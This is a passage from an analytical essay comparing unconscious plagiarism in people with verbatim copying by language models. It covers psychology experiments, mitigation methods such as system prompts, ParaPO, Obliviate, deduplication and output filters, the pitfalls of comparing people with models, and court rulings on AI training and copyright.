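On the broader definition, the odds that the writers would count an expression as creative were still only about half as high for the OLMo models as for people. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 did about as poorly, although the researchers tested only five passages from each. People also score higher on the Creativity Index, which counts matches with existing text, although the writers did not.

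The criticism applies more to claims about creativity than to claims about copying. A sentence can be dull without being copied, and a widely used phrase can be exactly right in a new story. But searching for matching strings directly tests whether someone has written the same words before. The overlap rate in the study by Aerni and colleagues has a different weakness: its 50-character threshold treats a cliché and a distinctive sentence from one web page as the same kind of match.

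## Experiments on reducing copying in people and in models

The people who posted stories and reviews online had no instructions to avoid existing text, and most of the overlap rates for chatbots also come from prompts with no instruction to be original. People and chatbots might both copy less if asked to. Psychologists have tried warnings, payments and source checks on people, and computer scientists have tried instructions, further training and filters on models.

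### Telling people not to copy

Most experiments on unconscious copying already include a warning against it. The 20 percent rate that Marsh, Landau and Hicks found in 1997, for example, was measured after a warning, so it doesn't show how much the warning reduced copying. The rate in an unwarned group would be hard to interpret, since repeating an old idea is only an error if the instructions rule it out.

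Drawing tasks avoid this problem because researchers can count borrowed features regardless of the instructions. When Smith and colleagues had people draw creatures, each feature of the examples, such as a tail, appeared on average in 24 percent of the drawings by people who had seen the examples and in 11 percent of those by people who hadn't. In a later experiment, they found that telling one group to make their drawings very different from the examples did not reduce the resemblance, while telling another group to follow the examples increased it.

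Perhaps participants couldn't remember the examples well enough to avoid them. Marsh and colleagues tested this with their invented words, such as the three-letter fruit names ending in *d*. The table gives the share of participants' own words that matched the pattern for each category in the first experiment.

| What participants had seen | Same number of letters | Same number of syllables | Same ending | Average |
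|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that followed the pattern | 33% | 53% | 26% | 37% |
| Words with no consistent pattern | 12% | 34% | 8% | 18% |
| No words | 10% | 30% | 8% | 16% |

In another experiment, 21 people could look at the example words while they made up their own, and 23 could not. The first group's words still matched the patterns in the examples 29 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the second group. But the first group remembered the patterns better afterwards, getting 53 percent of the details right, compared with 43 percent.

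Marsh and colleagues take this as further evidence that people don't use the information they have. But even the group that could see the words got almost half the details wrong, so some of them may never have noticed the patterns and couldn't have deliberately avoided them. Avoiding a whole word on a visible list should be much easier.

### Time, an audience and a reward

Marsh, Landau and Hicks had more success when they told people to check their sources carefully. According to Elliman, people copied more under time pressure and less when they did the task alone with the experimenter, which made them less anonymous. Elliman gives the direction of these effects but not their size. All three results fit the view that checking a source takes time and effort, and the last suggests that people check more strictly when someone might notice a mistake.

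Paying people to avoid copying had less effect. When Stark and colleagues tried it, the rates were only slightly lower than in the same experiment without payment. That reduction comes from comparing two separate experiments, so it may partly reflect differences between the groups. Improving someone else's idea increased copying on the recall-own task with or without payment. Trying harder for a reward can't help people who misremember where an idea came from.

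Asking people directly where an idea came from doesn't solve this problem either. In Stark and Perfect's 2007 source test, participants claimed as their own 8.8 percent of other people's ideas that they had improved, compared with 3.3 percent of those they had imagined and 3.1 percent of those they had only heard again. Hollins and colleagues' two-column answer sheets also made little difference.

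People can mistake someone else's idea for their own within minutes of hearing it. Shearer (2004), in *Unconscious Plagiarism Within the Couple*, had 35 dating couples give each other advice on personal problems. Participants then thought of new ways to deal with their own problems and said where each idea came from. They copied their partner's advice more when the problem was in an area where they felt more experienced than their partner. Shearer had predicted this, reasoning that taking advice in one's own area of expertise threatens self-esteem and that claiming the idea removes the threat. However, people who know an area well are also more likely to have thought of the advice before hearing it, so some of the difference could be coincidence.

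Careful checking therefore reduces copying that happens because people don't stop to think. It is much less effective at stopping them from copying ideas they have worked on, and telling people to be different has little effect on borrowed features they may not have noticed.

### Telling a chatbot not to copy

Chatbot developers usually write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their study with two system prompts. The first, which Anthropic used for its public Claude chatbot, had no instruction to be original. The second included an instruction not to reproduce existing text from the internet.

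The Claude prompt reduced the average overlap rate slightly but consistently. The specific instruction usually reduced it more. The average fell from about 16 percent to about 6 percent for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models.

Long copies were harder to prevent. With the Claude prompt, matches of more than about 100 characters were as common as before. The specific instruction made them rarer and shortened the longest ones, but the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, or roughly a hundred words. Asking for original text therefore usually reduces overlap, but doesn't guarantee that a given answer contains no long copy.

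The instruction must work differently in a model than in a person. A person can consider where an idea came from, but a model has no record of its sources to consult, so the instruction can only change which tokens the model is likely to produce. Some of the reduction may come from replacing stock phrases, which count towards the overlap rate although nobody would call them copied.

### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

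Developers can also change the model itself. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording.

To find text that the model had memorized, they gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely. They then paired each passage with a paraphrase written by a larger model.

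The last step used a standard method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the paraphrase *y* was the preferred text and the original *x* the rejected one. If π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives a text during training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it gave before, the training program minimizes

−log σ(*β* log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)] − *β* log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)])

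The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a scaling factor. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If *β* is 1 and the model doubles the paraphrase's probability and halves the original's, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

The researchers tested the resulting model on passages they had not used for training. The web and book columns in the table show the share of passages where the model's continuation was close enough to the original to count as copied. The creative column shows the share of 11-grams in the model's stories, poems and speeches that appear in a large collection of text. The last column shows how often the model could recite the opening of an old book or poem when asked, which is copying that a user wants.

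| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Trained to forget the test books | 28.2% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Trained on the paraphrases alone | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO with randomly chosen passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

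Training a model to forget particular books reduced copying from those books but had almost no effect on copying in its creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying on all three tests, and it worked much better with memorized passages than with random ones. In 10,000 documents that the researchers had not used for training, ParaPO mainly lowered the probability of text that had been very easy for the model to predict. The model had apparently learned to avoid text that resembles something memorized, whatever its subject, which is a crude version of a person rejecting an idea because it feels familiar.

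The main drawback is that the model almost lost the ability to quote on request. Its scores also fell from 58.0 to 53.5 on a mathematics test and from 64.0 to 61.2 on a general knowledge test. The drawbacks were smaller for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which still recited 12.5 percent of the requested openings (down from 31.0) and did slightly better at mathematics.

To keep the useful quotations, Chen and colleagues added a switch to the system prompt. When the prompt included "Copying: Yes", they reversed the training preference to favor the original wording. They also mixed in ordinary chatbot training data and tested this version on Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot built from the same Llama model.

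| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Told not to reproduce text | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

An instruction alone barely changed Tulu's creative writing (second row), but a similar instruction cut the overlap rate of Llama 3.1 chatbots by more than half. The two studies used different wording, tasks and measures, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. With the switch, the model could still quote, but turning copying off lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 32.8 to 23.9.

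Ordinary chatbot training had already reduced copying in creative writing more than ParaPO did, since the Llama model that Tulu is built from scored 17.3 percent. Padmakumar and colleagues likewise found that such training made OLMo more original, but Lu and colleagues found the opposite for other models.

ParaPO mainly breaks up long copies. In speeches written by the Llama model, the share of 11-grams found in the collection fell from 22.3 to 13.7 percent, while the share of 5-grams hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model still starts to reproduce a memorized passage but then departs from it. They did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

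The ParaPO paper also acknowledges that the method doesn't address copied events, characters or style. If a model retells a passage in new words without naming the source, instead of reproducing it verbatim, its regurgitation rate falls, but its behavior becomes more like Jung's typical case of unconscious copying.

### Protecting particular texts

A developer who knows which text a model must not reproduce can use a narrower method. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) trained a model to avoid the original token at regular intervals in each chosen text, typically for one token after every five, and to choose among the next most probable tokens instead. They trained it to keep its old predictions everywhere else.

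Russinovich and Salem first made four models memorize ten articles of about 380 words. Before treatment, the longest match between a model's output and the original was more than 360 words, and afterwards it was 4 or 5. The results were similar for extracts from well-known books that the models had memorized in their original training. Scores on general tests stayed within about 1 percent of their earlier values. By design, the models could still discuss the content. The method protects only the texts on the developer's list, and they don't claim that it would stop a determined attacker.

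### Removing duplicates from the training data

Repetition is the main reason that models memorize text, so developers can also delete all but one copy of any document or long string that appears more than once in the data before training. This can work very well, as it did for the small models that Morris and colleagues trained.

Removing duplicates thoroughly is harder with text from the web. A search for duplicate documents will miss a speech quoted in a hundred different articles. A search for identical strings will find the speech but can miss versions with small changes. One passage in Shilov and colleagues' study had about 1,000 exact copies and 4,000 near-copies. If each near-copy counts for only 0.2 of an exact copy, deleting all but one of the exact copies would still leave the equivalent of about 800 exact copies. Removing duplicates also has no effect on an already trained model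 unless the developer retrains it.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. The developer builds an index of text to protect, and a program searches the draft for strings in the index. If a match is longer than some limit, the program can block the answer, cut it short or ask the model for another. Aerni and colleagues saw signs of such filters during their tests. Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "recitation", and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped in the middle of a sentence. The researchers left failed requests out of their analysis, which may partly explain why Gemini had the lowest overlap rate.

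It is difficult to set the match length at which a filter should block an answer. A limit of 100 characters would stop about 2.5 percent of the models' answers. Even if every character in those answers matched, they would account for only about 2.5 percentage points of an average overlap rate between 7 and 15 percent, so most of the overlap would get through. A limit of 50 characters would stop about two thirds of the answers, many of them for stock phrases. It would also stop about a third of the human texts.

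A filter that looks for exact matches also misses the altered parts of copies with small changes, such as GPT-4's version of the taxi investigation. Looser matching would catch more of them but would block more text that wasn't copied. No filter can catch a copy of text outside its index, and a simple one will block a properly credited quotation. Aerni and colleagues add that attackers can use filters to learn private information, since a blocked answer reveals that the text is in the index.

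A filter resembles the source test by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, in which participants went through a list of old and new ideas. The researchers could make that list only because they had recorded the first session. Similarly, a developer can search its copy of the training data before releasing an answer. Users usually can't, because most developers keep the data private.

Songwriters have no searchable record of everything they have heard. They can check a melody against published songs, but they can't tell from a match whether they remembered the song or came up with the same notes independently.

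## What a valid comparison between people and models requires

Brown and Murphy's participants copied 3 to 9 percent of their answers, and 7 to 15 percent of the characters in chatbots' answers overlap with the web. These two figures measure such different things that we can't conclude from them that models copy about as much as people do, or slightly more.

| | Laboratory experiments on people | Chatbots' overlap with the web |
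|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 to 9 percent | 7 to 15 percent |
| Unit counted | A repeated answer, such as "canary" | A character inside a matching string |
| Denominator | All the answers a participant gives | All the characters in a text |
| Exposure | Known: answers from the same session | Unknown: a web index stands in for the training data |
| Shortest match that counts | One word | 50 characters |
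| Evidence of unawareness | Indirect, such as instructions and confidence ratings | None |

The overlap rate is not a valid way to compare people with models. No bird's name reaches the 50 characters needed to count as overlap, so a participant who copied every answer would still have a rate of zero, while a chatbot can get a high rate from stock phrases without repeating anyone's idea. About 75 percent of Brown and Murphy's participants copied at least once, and about 68 percent of the models' texts contained a match, but those percentages aren't comparable either.

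In a valid comparison, people and models do the same task, and researchers score both in the same way. Both can do three tasks: ordinary writing, continuing a text from its opening, and saying where a passage came from.

### Ordinary writing

This comparison has the most data, including the studies by Aerni and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues. Its main gap is that nobody knows what the human writers had read or whether they wrote without help.

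Gurevich and Johnson (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, avoided the first problem by supplying the text. People heard 300-word texts once, without being warned of a memory test. Six days later, when asked to describe some scenes, they reliably reproduced sentences they had heard, although nobody had asked them to recall anything. This is a close human counterpart to non-adversarial reproduction. It shows that people can reuse whole sentences after one hearing, but not whether they thought the sentences were their own.

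Researchers could run the same experiment on people and models. Wei and colleagues have already shown how to insert chosen texts into a model's training data. People could read the same texts, and both people and models could then write about the same scenes. The number of exposures would have to vary, because a person may reuse a sentence after reading it once, but a model rarely reproduces a sentence after one exposure.

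### Continuing a text from its opening

The human equivalent of an extraction test is cued recall, in which someone hears or reads part of a text and continues it from memory. Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010), in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, tested a 74-year-old man, JB, who had learned all 10,565 lines of the poem. He estimated that this took between 3,000 and 4,000 hours over nine years. The experimenters read him two lines and asked for the next ten, about 87 words. Over 24 trials he got 88 percent of the words right, although in 13 of them he needed a few extra words to get started.

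JB's score also depends heavily on the scoring rule. He recalled every word in only three of the 24 passages. He would pass on about 17 if a tenth of the words could be wrong, which is roughly what Cooper and colleagues allow in their near-verbatim test. A researcher could therefore report the same performance as 88, 71 or 13 percent. Applying the strictest rule to models and the loosest to people would make the comparison useless.

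Some tests of model memorization already use famous speeches and songs that many people partly know, so people could take the same tests. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes giving GPT-3 models the first 100 words of famous speeches, novels, monologues and song lyrics. The researchers compared the next 50 words of each model's output with the original using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted a continuation as memorized if it scored at least 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. One GPT-3 model reached that score on up to 20 of 100 speeches, depending on the style of the prompt.

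People who have not set out to memorize anything recall much less than JB. In *Memorabeatlia* (1990), 76 students given the titles and first lines of Beatles songs recalled 21 percent of the lines, with very few errors. They were most likely to recall lines that came early or were repeated often. *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories* (Rubin, 2009) describes an experiment in which students heard a ballad ten times and recalled about 60 percent of it ten minutes later.

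But these tests all use verse, in which rhyme and rhythm limit what the next word can be. According to *Optimizing song retention through the spacing effect*, people's memory for specific words in prose gets much worse over short delays, while their recall of phrases in lyric poetry does not. JB's score and the Beatles figure therefore probably overstate how well people could continue a novel.

### Memory for the wording of prose

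People can remember the exact words of passages they have met many times, although psychologists long thought that people keep the meaning of prose and quickly lose the words. In *Very long-term memory for prose and verse*, Rubin (1977) asked students to recall five passages they had learned while growing up. The students recalled only parts of the passages, but they recalled those parts exactly, and prompts such as first letters helped them recall more.

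People also retain some wording after reading prose once. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, had 41 students read 32 pages of a popular science book without telling them about a later memory test. They then saw each page in two versions, the one they had read and one with a single unimportant word replaced by a synonym, and chose between them. Someone who remembers a share *r* of the words and guesses the rest will choose correctly with probability

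*c* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2

so *r* = 2*c* − 1. Immediately after reading, participants were right about 60 percent of the time, which means that they remembered 20.9 percent of the words. After a week they remembered 7.3 percent, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

Recognizing one word out of two is much easier than producing a sentence, so these percentages are not extraction rates. *Video, text, and memory* also tested recognition of a text's wording, and found that recognition got worse over the first day. Wang and colleagues asked people to write out a short story they had just read, but graded the results by similarity of meaning, so a good paraphrase could score as well as a quotation. They have released their human data, which might allow someone to score the same answers by wording.

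Another method comes closer to the extraction probability. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, each repeated between one and three times, and stopped at intervals to ask for the next word. The share of people who get a word right estimates the probability that a person would produce it, much like one factor in the extraction formula. On the first showing of one passage, GPT-2 did well on the same words as people, with a correlation of 0.87. By the third showing, the correlation had fallen to 0.05, and the model had become nearly perfect while people had improved only modestly.

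GPT-2 still had the earlier showings in its input, so this did not test its memory of training data. Researchers could use the same method with a book that people had read months before. None of these studies measures how often readers of a novel can continue a passage word for word, the figure we would need to compare with the extraction rates for *Harry Potter* or *The Great Gatsby*.

### Saying where a passage came from

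Psychologists have plenty of data on how well people judge sources, but much less data exists for models. Aerni and colleagues found that models credit quotations unreliably, but they examined several examples by hand and did not calculate a rate. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could match usernames to personalities, which is a different task from recognizing its own copying.

A matched test would start with passages that a person or model had just written. Some would be copies of texts that the researchers had supplied earlier, and others would match no existing text. The researchers would then ask the person or model whether each passage was new and, if not, where it came from. The test needs new passages because a model that labelled everything as existing text would catch every copy without being able to tell copies from new writing. If a model labels 60 percent of its copies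 as existing text, that means little when it also labels 55 percent of its new passages that way.

Asking people whether they remember something also misses part of what they know. When Kuhbandner's participants said they were guessing, they still remembered about 10 percent of the words, both immediately and a week later. Someone may therefore sincerely report no memory of a passage that influenced their writing. Researchers would need to know what people had read as well as what they say they remember.

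### Common phrases and coincidental matches

Stock phrases make up much of the overlap for people and models, so a comparison should separate them from distinctive text. Counting copies in the training data does not reliably do this, because distinctive text can be frequent too. Prashanth and colleagues put memorized text with more than five copies in a separate category, and found that this limit worked at least as well as one or ten. That category includes a Bible passage with 175 copies, which is frequent because websites reprint the same text, whereas a cliché is frequent because many people have written it independently. Excluding everything frequent would also remove much of the text that models are most likely to memorize.

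If a phrase appears on many pages and the sentences before and after it are the same on most of them, those pages are probably copies of one text. If the surrounding sentences differ, the phrase is probably in common use. But Aerni and colleagues describe the boundary between the two cases as fuzzy and subjective, so it would be sensible to report results with and without the common phrases.

Distinctive wording can also recur by coincidence, as one of the ballad experiments in Rubin's chapter shows. The experimenters changed "mighty rough road" to "mighty tough road" and "saying Steve" to "telling Steve", which made the lines less alliterative. None of the 27 students who heard the altered ballad recalled either new phrase correctly. One wrote "mighty rough road" and two wrote "saying Steve", although they had never heard those versions. Someone who compared these answers with the original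 ballad would have wrongly concluded that the students remembered it.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists, among its questions for tests of models, whether similar output would arise without access to the original work. Researchers could answer this for people by having half the participants read one text and half another, then having everyone write on both subjects. Any matches with the text a participant didn't read would be coincidences. For models, researchers could train a second model without the text.

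If *o* is the observed share of texts with a match and *c* is the share expected by chance, the share *k* that match for some other reason is approximately

*k* = (*o* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Kuhbandner's correction is the same formula with a chance rate of one half. The correction can change a comparison. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, about 32 percent of the human texts and 68 percent of the model texts contained a match, so the models' rate was about twice as high. If 20 percent of both kinds of text would match by chance, the corrected rates would be 15 and 60 percent, and the models' rate would be four times as high. But the models' chance rate could be higher than people's if models write more conventionally. If it were 50 percent and people's were still 20 percent, the models' corrected rate would be 36 percent, or 2.4 times the human rate. Nobody has measured these chance rates,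 so we don't know which correction is closest to the truth.

### Choosing the writers and their conditions

A baseline for unconscious copying should come from people who write without the web, a chatbot or their own notes. The models should have no search tool either. Supervising the writers would prevent most deliberate plagiarism, which was common among the film reviews with the highest overlap rates.

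Removing human texts because they overlap heavily with existing text is a poor way to exclude cheating. If researchers dropped every human text with an overlap rate above 80 percent, they would lower the human average whether or not the writers had cheated. The same rule would also remove the model answers that consist almost entirely of existing text. A better rule would use evidence of how people wrote, such as screen recordings, rather than how much their text matched.

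The choice of human writers for the baseline depends on the claim. Forum users are a suitable baseline if a chatbot's explanation replaces a forum post, but a poor one for a claim about novelists. Saakyan and colleagues, who used *New Yorker* fiction, kept the subject the same across human and model texts by summarizing each human passage and having a model write a new one of similar length from the summary. They also chose human passages absent from the models' training data, so that the passages would not match their own copies there.

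The human and model texts need to be the same length because a longer text has more chances to contain a copy. If each stretch of 100 words independently has a 5 percent chance of containing a match, a 500-word text has a chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 percent. A model that writes longer answers than a person would seem to copy more, even if both copied at the same rate per word.

### Paraphrases and rare long copies

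Counting only exact wording probably favours people, because they often retell things in their own words. Haviv and colleagues point out that tests for exact matches miss output that rewords a novel but keeps its distinctive characters and plot. They also argue that these tests count generic material that matters little. A comparison should therefore report exact copies and close retellings separately, and the judges should not know whether a person or a model wrote each text.

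The judges would also need a rule for separating copying from ordinary influence. In another experiment that Rubin describes, students who had learned five ballads wrote a new one, which typically had about half of the 30 features the researchers looked for. The students could state only about a quarter of the features as rules. For example, all 14 left out any description of the setting, but none mentioned this as a rule. Counting every shared feature as copying would include style that the students had absorbed without knowing it.

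The average is also a poor measure of long copies, which are rare but matter most to the people who wrote the originals. Only about 0.01 percent of the models' answers contained a 1,000-character match, and measuring anything so rare in human writing requires a large sample. If researchers find no such match in *n* texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Even if none of the 6,388 human texts had contained an accidental 1,000-character match, the human rate could still have been about 0.05 percent, five times the models' rate. Showing that it was below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 texts with no such match.

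### From a rate to a number of copies

Even a very low rate produces many copies if a model writes enough. Assume that a chatbot gives a billion answers, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If 0.01 percent of them contain a 1,000-character match, that makes

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 answers

A writer who produced three texts of similar length every day for fifty years would write about 55,000 in all. At the same rate, five or six of them would contain a long copy. The chatbot's total is much larger because a billion answers equal the lifetime output of about 18,000 such writers.

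The total depends on the 0.01 percent rate, which is based on only a handful of the roughly 50,000 answers the eleven models wrote for the study. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The rate also depends on what people ask for. Aerni and colleagues looked at the five longest matches in each model's tutorials, and all but one contained code or configuration files. A chatbot that mostly wrote tutorials would probably produce more long copies than one that mostly wrote stories, and many of them would be standard code.

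### Whether equal rates mean equal harm

Suppose a better study found that people and models produce long copies at the same rate. A defender of models could then argue that models do no more harm than people, because a text that a person would otherwise have written is no more likely to contain a long copy if a model writes it.

This works only if each answer replaces a human text. If a model gives *N* answers, *R* of which replace texts that people would have written, the number of copies changes by

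*N* × *r*<sub>model</sub> − *R* × *r*<sub>human</sub>

If a model writes a billion answers, and both the model and people copy in 0.01 percent of their texts, the model produces 100,000 copies. If every answer replaces a text that a person would have written, the total number of copies doesn't change. If only a fifth do, there are 80,000 more copies than there would have been without the model. Total copying can therefore rise even when the rates are equal, because models make it easy to produce text that nobody would have written otherwise.

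Defenders can reply that the rate per work is still the right measure, because judging by the total would penalize a model for being widely used. A popular model will produce more copies than an unpopular one even if it copies less often, and any model will produce more than a single writer. This is a good reply to the claim that models are worse copiers than people, since that claim is about how often each copies per work. The rate is also the right basis for choosing between two models for the same job.

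The rate of copying per text written is a poor measure of how copying affects the original authors. People have read different things, so their accidental copies are probably spread over many sources. Everyone who uses a model draws on the same weights, and extraction tests show that the book text a model has memorized is concentrated in a few books. If 100,000 copies were spread evenly over 50,000 works, each work would be copied twice. If they were spread evenly over 500 works, each would be copied 200 times, though the rate per text written would be the same.

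The harm also depends on what is copied and who sees it. Software licences are among the texts a model is most likely to repeat, and another copy of one hurts nobody. Many chatbot answers have only one reader, while the stories and reviews in the human baseline were all public. However, Aerni and colleagues warn that users may publish copied text because they think it is new. An estimate of harm would therefore need to include both how many copies the model produces and how many of them people publish.

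## How courts and policy bodies use the comparison with human memory

Courts and government agencies have had to decide whether to treat a model like a human reader, though they had no good measurement of how the two compare. They mostly use the comparison to work out when a developer needs the copyright owner's permission. A developer copies works into a training set, the trained weights retain something of them, and the finished model produces answers. These steps roughly parallel a person's reading, memory and writing, but the comparison favours developers at some steps and copyright owners at others.

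### The argument for treating a model like a reader

Copyright gives owners control over copying but not over reading. Someone who reads a novel, remembers much of it and later writes another novel infringes only if the new book takes too much from the old one. Supporters of parity between humans and models argue that if training is a kind of learning, courts should judge a model by its outputs, and training it on a book should need no more permission than reading the book.

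Judge William Alsup accepted a version of this argument in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Alsup wrote that people may have to pay for a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors objected that Anthropic had trained its models to memorize the creative parts of their books. Alsup replied that a person could lawfully read the modern classics, memorize them and imitate a blend of their best writing. He concluded that the training was fair use, an American defence that allows some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

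The authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing copies to users, and Anthropic had placed a filter between the model and its users, so the decision doesn't establish how the law treats a model that recites a book. Alsup also refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. This fits the comparison, since a person who steals a book can't justify the theft by reading it. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and *The Rio Times* reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July.

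Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but rejected the comparison with people. Alsup had likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought that teaching children was nothing like building a product that one person could use to produce countless competing works. Meta won because the plaintiffs suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, but Chhabria said that training without permission would often be illegal.

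The evidence of memorization in *Kadrey* was also weak. Even with prompts designed to extract text, Meta's models produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, by lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, either. The evidence would have been much stronger if J. K. Rowling had sued over Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized most of the first *Harry Potter* book.

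Both decisions came from trial judges, so other courts don't have to follow them. *The Rio Times* reported that in September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence by ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling leaves the main question open.

### Replies based on the limits of human memory

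In the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office rejects the claim that training is fair use because it resembles human learning. The Office points out that people have no general right to copy works in order to learn from them. A student can't copy every book in a library to get an education, but has to buy or borrow lawfully acquired copies.

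The office also argues that people and machines learn differently. In its view, people retain only "imperfect impressions" of what they read, filtered through their personalities and experiences. Training involves making perfect copies, which a computer can analyse almost instantly. The resulting model can create at superhuman speed and scale.

This argument compares a person's memory with the developer's training set, which is more like a person's bookshelf. The model's weights are the closest counterpart to a memory, and they have room for perfect copies of only a tiny fraction of the training data. The contrast is justified for the few works that a model can reproduce almost exactly, but for most works the model's impression is imperfect too. This objection doesn't affect the office's point about speed and scale, which doesn't depend on memory.

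Brauneis (2024) develops the argument in more detail in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, which the office quotes. Human authors usually pay for most of the copyrighted works they learn from, either directly, for example by buying books, or indirectly, for example by watching programmes with advertisements. No rule frees them from copyright just because they are learning. Anyone who wants to exempt machine training from copyright therefore needs a reason to treat machines better than people.

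One proposed reason for exempting AI training from copyright is that training doesn't use a work's expression. Brauneis replies that people use "expression" in three senses. In one sense, training does use expression. In another, neither training nor human learning uses it, so the exemption would have to cover human learning too. In the third, a use is expressive if it produces an aesthetic reaction. Only this sense distinguishes machines from people, because computers don't have such reactions. Brauneis thinks an exemption on that basis would be bad policy, because copyright protects what people can learn from a work as well as the pleasure it gives them.

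Another argument is that training is equivalent to reading, which copyright doesn't restrict. Brauneis argues that reading is unrestricted because human abilities are limited. People read slowly, forget most of the wording and can write only so much, so owners lose little when anyone may read their books. In Brauneis's view, training probably exceeds these limits, so the reason for leaving reading unrestricted may not apply to it.

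The experiments only partly support the claim about forgetting. Models retain the wording of heavily duplicated works far better than ordinary readers seem to. But when a work appears only once in the training data, a model may retain less of its wording than a person who has read it once.

Copyright doesn't restrict what people with exceptional memories may read. JB, who memorized *Paradise Lost*, could have learned a modern poem from a book without asking the poet. If human limits explain this rule, they must be the limits of people in general, not those of each reader.

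Brauneis regards regurgitation as plain infringement but expects developers to make it very rare. The article's main question is whether developers need permission to train a model that never produces a close copy. On Brauneis's argument, a developer could owe money to authors whose work it was trained on, even if its model copied less than people do.

### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

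In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, on whether a model's weights count in law as containing a copy of a work. If they do, the developer may infringe copyright even if the model never outputs any of the work. People who want the law to treat models and human readers alike think that what a model retains should matter no more than what a reader remembers.

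In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court ruled out coincidence because they were too long and complex. According to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and their outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to disclose its revenue from the reproductions and pay damages.

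An exception in EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The Munich court accepted that developers could use this exception to assemble training data, but did not extend it to memorization. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, criticizes the court for treating statistical patterns in the weights as fixed copies. The post argues that the ruling undermines the exception, because memorization can be an incidental result of permitted training. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, and HLC lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

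In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty conceded that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its training claim. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyrights (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge disagreed because the weights did not store the photographs.

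In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which it argues doesn't require an actual copy to exist. A High Court judge said the issue has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

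The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. GEMA showed that particular models output particular lyrics, whereas Getty argued about how Stability had made the model as a whole. A model can contain nine often-repeated lyrics and still retain almost nothing of most photographs in its training set. The courts did disagree on the law, since the Munich court thought it was enough that the model could reproduce the work, while the London court looked for a copy stored in the weights.

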